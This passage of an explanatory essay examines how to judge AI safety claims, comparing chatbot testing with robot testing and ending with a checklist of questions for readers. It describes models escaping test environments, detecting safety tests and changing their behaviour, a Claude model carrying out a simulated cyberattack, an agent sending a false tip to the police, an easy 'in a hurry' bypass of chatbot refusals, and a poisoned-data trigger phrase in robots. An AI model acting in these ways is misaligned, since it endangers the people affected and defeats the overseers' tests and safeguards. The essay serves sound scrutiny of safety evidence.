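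Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another monitor that works much like a robot's safety filter. It detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor may not react when an agent with permission to use the internet fills in an ordinary form. If the company later reports no escapes, readers will also need to know how many attempts were blocked, just as they need to know how often an operator stopped a robot.

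### Where software testing differs from robot testing

Software tests are easy to repeat. The election study collected about 10,000 times as many answers as the median number of trials per task in Abuelsamen's audit of robot hands. A sample that large nearly eliminates sampling error, at least in theory.

But answers to similar questions tend to be wrong together. If a chatbot has the wrong registration deadline for Michigan, it may repeat the error in every answer about that state. If the 151,872 answers were split equally among the seven products and spread evenly over the 63 races, each product gave about 21,700. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same race, the same value assumed for the robot with five objects, those 21,700 answers carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. An error rate of one in three would then have a margin of error of about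 six percentage points either way. That is still easily precise enough to distinguish Claude's error rate from ChatGPT's, but not from Copilot's with much confidence.

Different wordings of the same question don't solve this. Testers need more races, states and languages.

A larger difference is that people deliberately look for weaknesses in chatbots, whereas walls aren't positioned to exploit a robot's weak brakes. If one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including one. But attackers don't choose prompts at random. They need only one that works, and they can share it with others the same day. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT over several months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day.

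A bound from random prompts is therefore of little use against attackers, though it can still be useful for ordinary users. People often confuse the two cases. NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters who wanted to know whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbot that the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Google's Gemini had given at least one voter a list of candidates.

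OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Both points are relevant to how often voters receive such lists, but they don't address NPR's finding that the refusals were easy to get around. "In a hurry" is a simple phrase that a real voter might type.

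A model may also detect that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*, OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, test runs are no longer a representative sample of behaviour in deployment, and adding more of them won't correct for this. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of testing, because a deceptive system could look for features that occur only in tests.

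A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use, while one that thinks it is attacking a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. The second effect could excuse the break-ins, since Claude had been told during the test that nothing was real. To check this, Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. So the false belief did not fully explain the attack, at least in that transcript. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

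This kind of paired test is much easier with software than with robots, because testers can't put a robot and the people and objects around it back exactly where they were. They can restart a model from the same point in a conversation as often as they like and change one sentence.

These differences will shrink as robots come to rely on the same models as chatbots. Sinha and colleagues warn that poisoned training data could plant a hidden trigger in a robot, so that a harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" suppresses its safety rules. An attacker could also edit warning signs out of the robot's camera images. Ordinary hardware trials would probably not reveal either problem, however many were run.

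### What developers have to report

Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to publish more about its models' behaviour. It also publishes a system card with each new model and, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a risk report every three to six months. These commitments produce a good deal of evidence, including much of what this section cites, but the company chooses what to count and how.

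In November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The missing measures include independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and legal powers to access models.

A reporting deadline could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its message to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery. Shortening that earlier delay would take a rule requiring companies to search their transcripts and measure how much the search misses. Independent access would let outsiders test the product people actually use. They could then settle a dispute like the one over Claude's election answers within an afternoon.

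Even a well-measured rate for an AI agent would be hard to judge without a human baseline like the one for Waymo's cars. No comparable record exists of how often people send false tips to the police through a web form.

### Questions for any safety claim

A reader who meets a statement such as "we found no serious incidents" can ask:

1. What would have counted as serious, and did someone write that down before looking?
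2. How many of the runs could have produced such an incident at all?
3. What do the runs have in common, such as a question, a state or a test builder?
4. Did the testers use the same version, instructions and safeguards as the public does, and has anything changed since?
5. Who looked for incidents, and what share of planted ones did they find?
6. How many times did a person or a monitor step in?
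7. If the claim relies on a proof, which of its assumptions has someone tested on the real system?
8. Did anyone try hard to make the system fail, and for how long?
9. Could the model tell that it was in a test, and did its behaviour change when testers altered the clues?
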